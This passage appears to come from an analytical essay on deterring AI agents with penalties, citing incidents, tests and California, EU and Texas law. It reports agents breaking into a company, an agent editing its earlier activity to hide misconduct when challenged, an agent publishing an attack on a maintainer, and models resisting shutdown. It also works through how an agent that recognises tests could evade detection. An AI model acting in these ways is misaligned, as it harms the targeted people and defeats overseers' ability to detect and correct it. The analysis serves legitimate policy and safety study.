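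OpenAI had not put the agents under its product safeguards, and no monitor was reading their reasoning. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Hugging Face's software detected the attack but failed to alert the on-call staff. The published accounts don't mention anyone telling the agents to expect a penalty. So the attack is evidence of what agents may do when almost none of the conditions for deterrence are present, but it can't show how they would have behaved if those conditions had been met.

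Lemieux and Abouzeid compared theories from criminology with 18 incidents from 2026, including this one. They conclude that nothing in those incidents corresponds to classical deterrence, which requires an offender to anticipate a penalty.

The finding counts against the view that fear of punishment already restrains AI agents. It is much weaker evidence that a threat could never work, because the study could include only misconduct that somebody had noticed and disclosed. It would have missed any agent that a threat had stopped from misbehaving.

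Limited evidence suggests that models respond to being watched. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5, one of the models that had attacked real companies in misconfigured tests, was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. In 12 of 20 runs of another experiment, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the possibility in its reasoning that it was being tested. Neither result shows that the model expected a penalty. Lemieux and Abouzeid also warn that penalties may teach an AI system to hide misconduct rather than stop it.

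The evidence for other measures is stronger. When Anthropic repeated one of its incidents with added signs that the attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often. OpenAI reported a hundredfold reduction in misconduct when it ran its models in the set-up used in its products. Each result comes from a single setting, and OpenAI's set-up combines several safeguards, so it is unclear which of them contributed most to the reduction. But the results suggest that, at present, stating the rules clearly and limiting what agents can reach prevent more misconduct than threatening the agents would.

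OpenAI now also rewards agents for stopping safely. In the example at the start of this section, breaking in was worth 50 points more to the agent than honest work. If the agent reported that it couldn't finish whenever honest work failed, and earned 60 points for each report, honest work would be worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 60 = 76 points, and the advantage of breaking in would fall to 14. The owner could then deter the agent with a much smaller threat, but if the reward were too generous, the agent might give up on tasks it could have finished.

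### When the system gets better at avoiding detection

A threat deters less as the chance of being caught falls. For the agent that gains 50 points by breaking in, the penalty must be 50 divided by that chance to cancel the gain.

| Expected chance of being caught | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100 |
| 10% | 500 |
| 1% | 5,000 |
| 0.1% | 50,000 |

This agent has only 800 points to lose. Once it estimates its chance of being caught at below about 6 per cent, its owner can't deter it with any penalty, however harsh.

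A more capable system is likely to be harder to deter, because it is more likely to succeed in the attack, avoid notice, make someone else look responsible, and prevent people from carrying out the penalty. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, when someone challenged an agent about its conduct, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. A very weak system may be just as hard to deter, because it doesn't understand the threat. Deterrence should therefore work best on systems between these extremes, which can foresee a penalty but can't escape it.

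Developers can raise an agent's expected chance of being caught by mixing tests with real work. If 20 of every 100 tempting opportunities are tests in which misconduct is always detected, an agent that can't tell the difference faces at least a 20 per cent chance of being caught each time. For the agent in the example, the expected loss would be 160 points, far more than it stands to gain. But suppose it learns to recognise 18 of the 20 tests and behaves well in those. Only two of the remaining 82 opportunities are tests, so its risk falls to about 2.4 per cent and its expected loss to about 20 points. It would then break in, even though its record in the tests would look excellent.

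Other AI systems could monitor the agents, since people can't keep up with thousands of agents working at machine speed. Kolt considers this promising but warns that the monitors may have the same weaknesses as the agents, and that a failure could do more damage if people had come to rely on the monitors.

### Whether threatening an AI would be wrong

Some philosophers think AI systems may have, or may soon have, interests that matter morally. If they do, threatening them needs the same kind of justification as threatening people. A fair legal system tells people the rules in advance, gives them a real chance to obey, and keeps punishment in proportion to the offence. An AI agent would have grounds for complaint on all three counts if nobody had explained the rules, its task was impossible, and the penalty for cheating was harsh.

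Arbel and colleagues avoid this question by looking only at behaviour. They don't claim that AI systems are conscious, and they think a penalty can work whether or not the system feels anything. They would regard consciousness as a further reason to make AI systems legal persons. Their focus on behaviour is a good answer to the objection that a machine without feelings can't be deterred, but it doesn't help if the machine does have feelings, because an effective threat can still be cruel.

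Copies make the problem worse. If a million copies of a model are running, punishing them all for what one has done may mean punishing 999,999 bystanders. Even if there is only a 1 per cent chance that the copies have interests, the expected number of beings harmed is about 10,000, which is a lot for a penalty that may not work. That figure assumes that every copy is a separate being, which nobody knows to be true, and that the penalty harms them, when it might be no worse for them than a pause.

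The objection is strongest against building an AI system to dread a loss so that people can threaten it. A government that threatens burglars with prison relies on a fear they already have, but a developer would be creating the fear, possibly in a being capable of suffering, when clear rules and restricted access might achieve more. The objection is much weaker against penalties that would be reasonable even without the aim of deterrence, such as cutting off the access of an agent that has just broken into a company. People are entitled to stop an attack, and they can usually do so without unnecessary harm to the system.

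Offers avoid some of these difficulties. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, partly because some models behave badly to avoid being shut down. The promise gives a model less reason to resist shutdown if its goals belong to its weights. Arbel and colleagues point out that it may not protect the agent if the agent is something other than the weights, such as a single conversation or a group of copies with a shared memory.

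### Making developers and operators answerable

A large AI company meets the conditions for deterrence far better than its agents do. It lasts for years, has a registered name, employs lawyers who explain the penalties, and has substantial assets that a court can seize. Lemieux and Abouzeid therefore assign the duty of prevention entirely to people and organisations. They give most of it to developers, who decide how to reward, restrict and monitor their models. Companies that run tests should keep them isolated and state which targets are allowed. Whoever puts an agent to work is responsible for its instructions and permissions, and online platforms should control who can open accounts and publish software. Lemieux and Abouzeid assign these duties according to who is able to prevent harm, and they caution that this doesn't settle who is legally liable.

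The OpenAI case shows why deterrence should target developers before AI agents. Staff noticed problematic behaviour in late May, but nobody responded adequately. When the message board caused an outage on 4 July, the company rebuilt the service and erased the board, but agents set it up again four days later. A manager with the authority and a strong incentive to stop the test in May would have been more useful than any threat against the agents. OpenAI has since told its responders to pause any suspicious activity that they can't clear within 30 minutes.

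Victims and regulators may struggle to find out who was responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing which AI model had done it. OpenAI made the connection four days later. It has since said that reviewing its records will take months, and it has been notifying dozens of other organisations. If the developer holds most of the evidence, the chance of punishing it depends partly on what it discloses.

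California and the European Union have tried to reduce this dependence by requiring reports. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the law defines these incidents narrowly, counting deception by a model only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Lemieux and Abouzeid think nearly all the incidents they studied appear to fall outside the law, though they leave the question to a fuller legal analysis. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

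Penalties in California and the European Union differ greatly. SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers under the AI Act up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, while 3 per cent of its turnover is $600 million. If it expects a 5 per cent chance of receiving the maximum fine, its expected cost is $50,000 under the Californian law and $30 million under the European one. Only the European fine is likely to affect a decision about whether to delay a product. Victims can also sue for damages, which could exceed either fine, but they have to show that the developer was at fault or that the law makes it liable without fault.

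A heavy penalty can discourage a company from looking for incidents or reporting them. Suppose a hidden incident has a 10 per cent chance of being discovered, and the fine for hiding it is $1 million. Hiding it then costs $100,000 on average, so a company that cares only about money will report it only if reporting costs less than that in fines, lawsuits and lost customers. A safe harbour, which protects companies from a penalty if they meet certain conditions, can lower the cost of reporting.

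Texas has had such a rule since January 2026. A developer can defend itself by showing that it found a violation through its own testing, or that it substantially followed a recognised framework for managing AI risks. The law mainly forbids building AI with the intention of causing particular harms, so it would have had little bearing on the Hugging Face attack. A safe harbour for such incidents should protect a company from fines for what it promptly reports, but still let victims claim compensation. If it also shielded the company from those claims, the company would have less reason to prevent the next attack.

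Individual operators can be much harder to reach. In February 2026 an AI agent published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a widely used piece of software, after he rejected its proposed change to the code. The person running the agent was anonymous and came forward only later, so until then Shambaugh had nobody to hold responsible. The certificate that Arbel and colleagues propose would have led him to an owner from the start, but only if something had made the operator use one. They don't expect enough people to adopt it voluntarily, and want governments to require it for access to markets and computing power. But someone running an open model on their own computer could publish a blog post without access to either.
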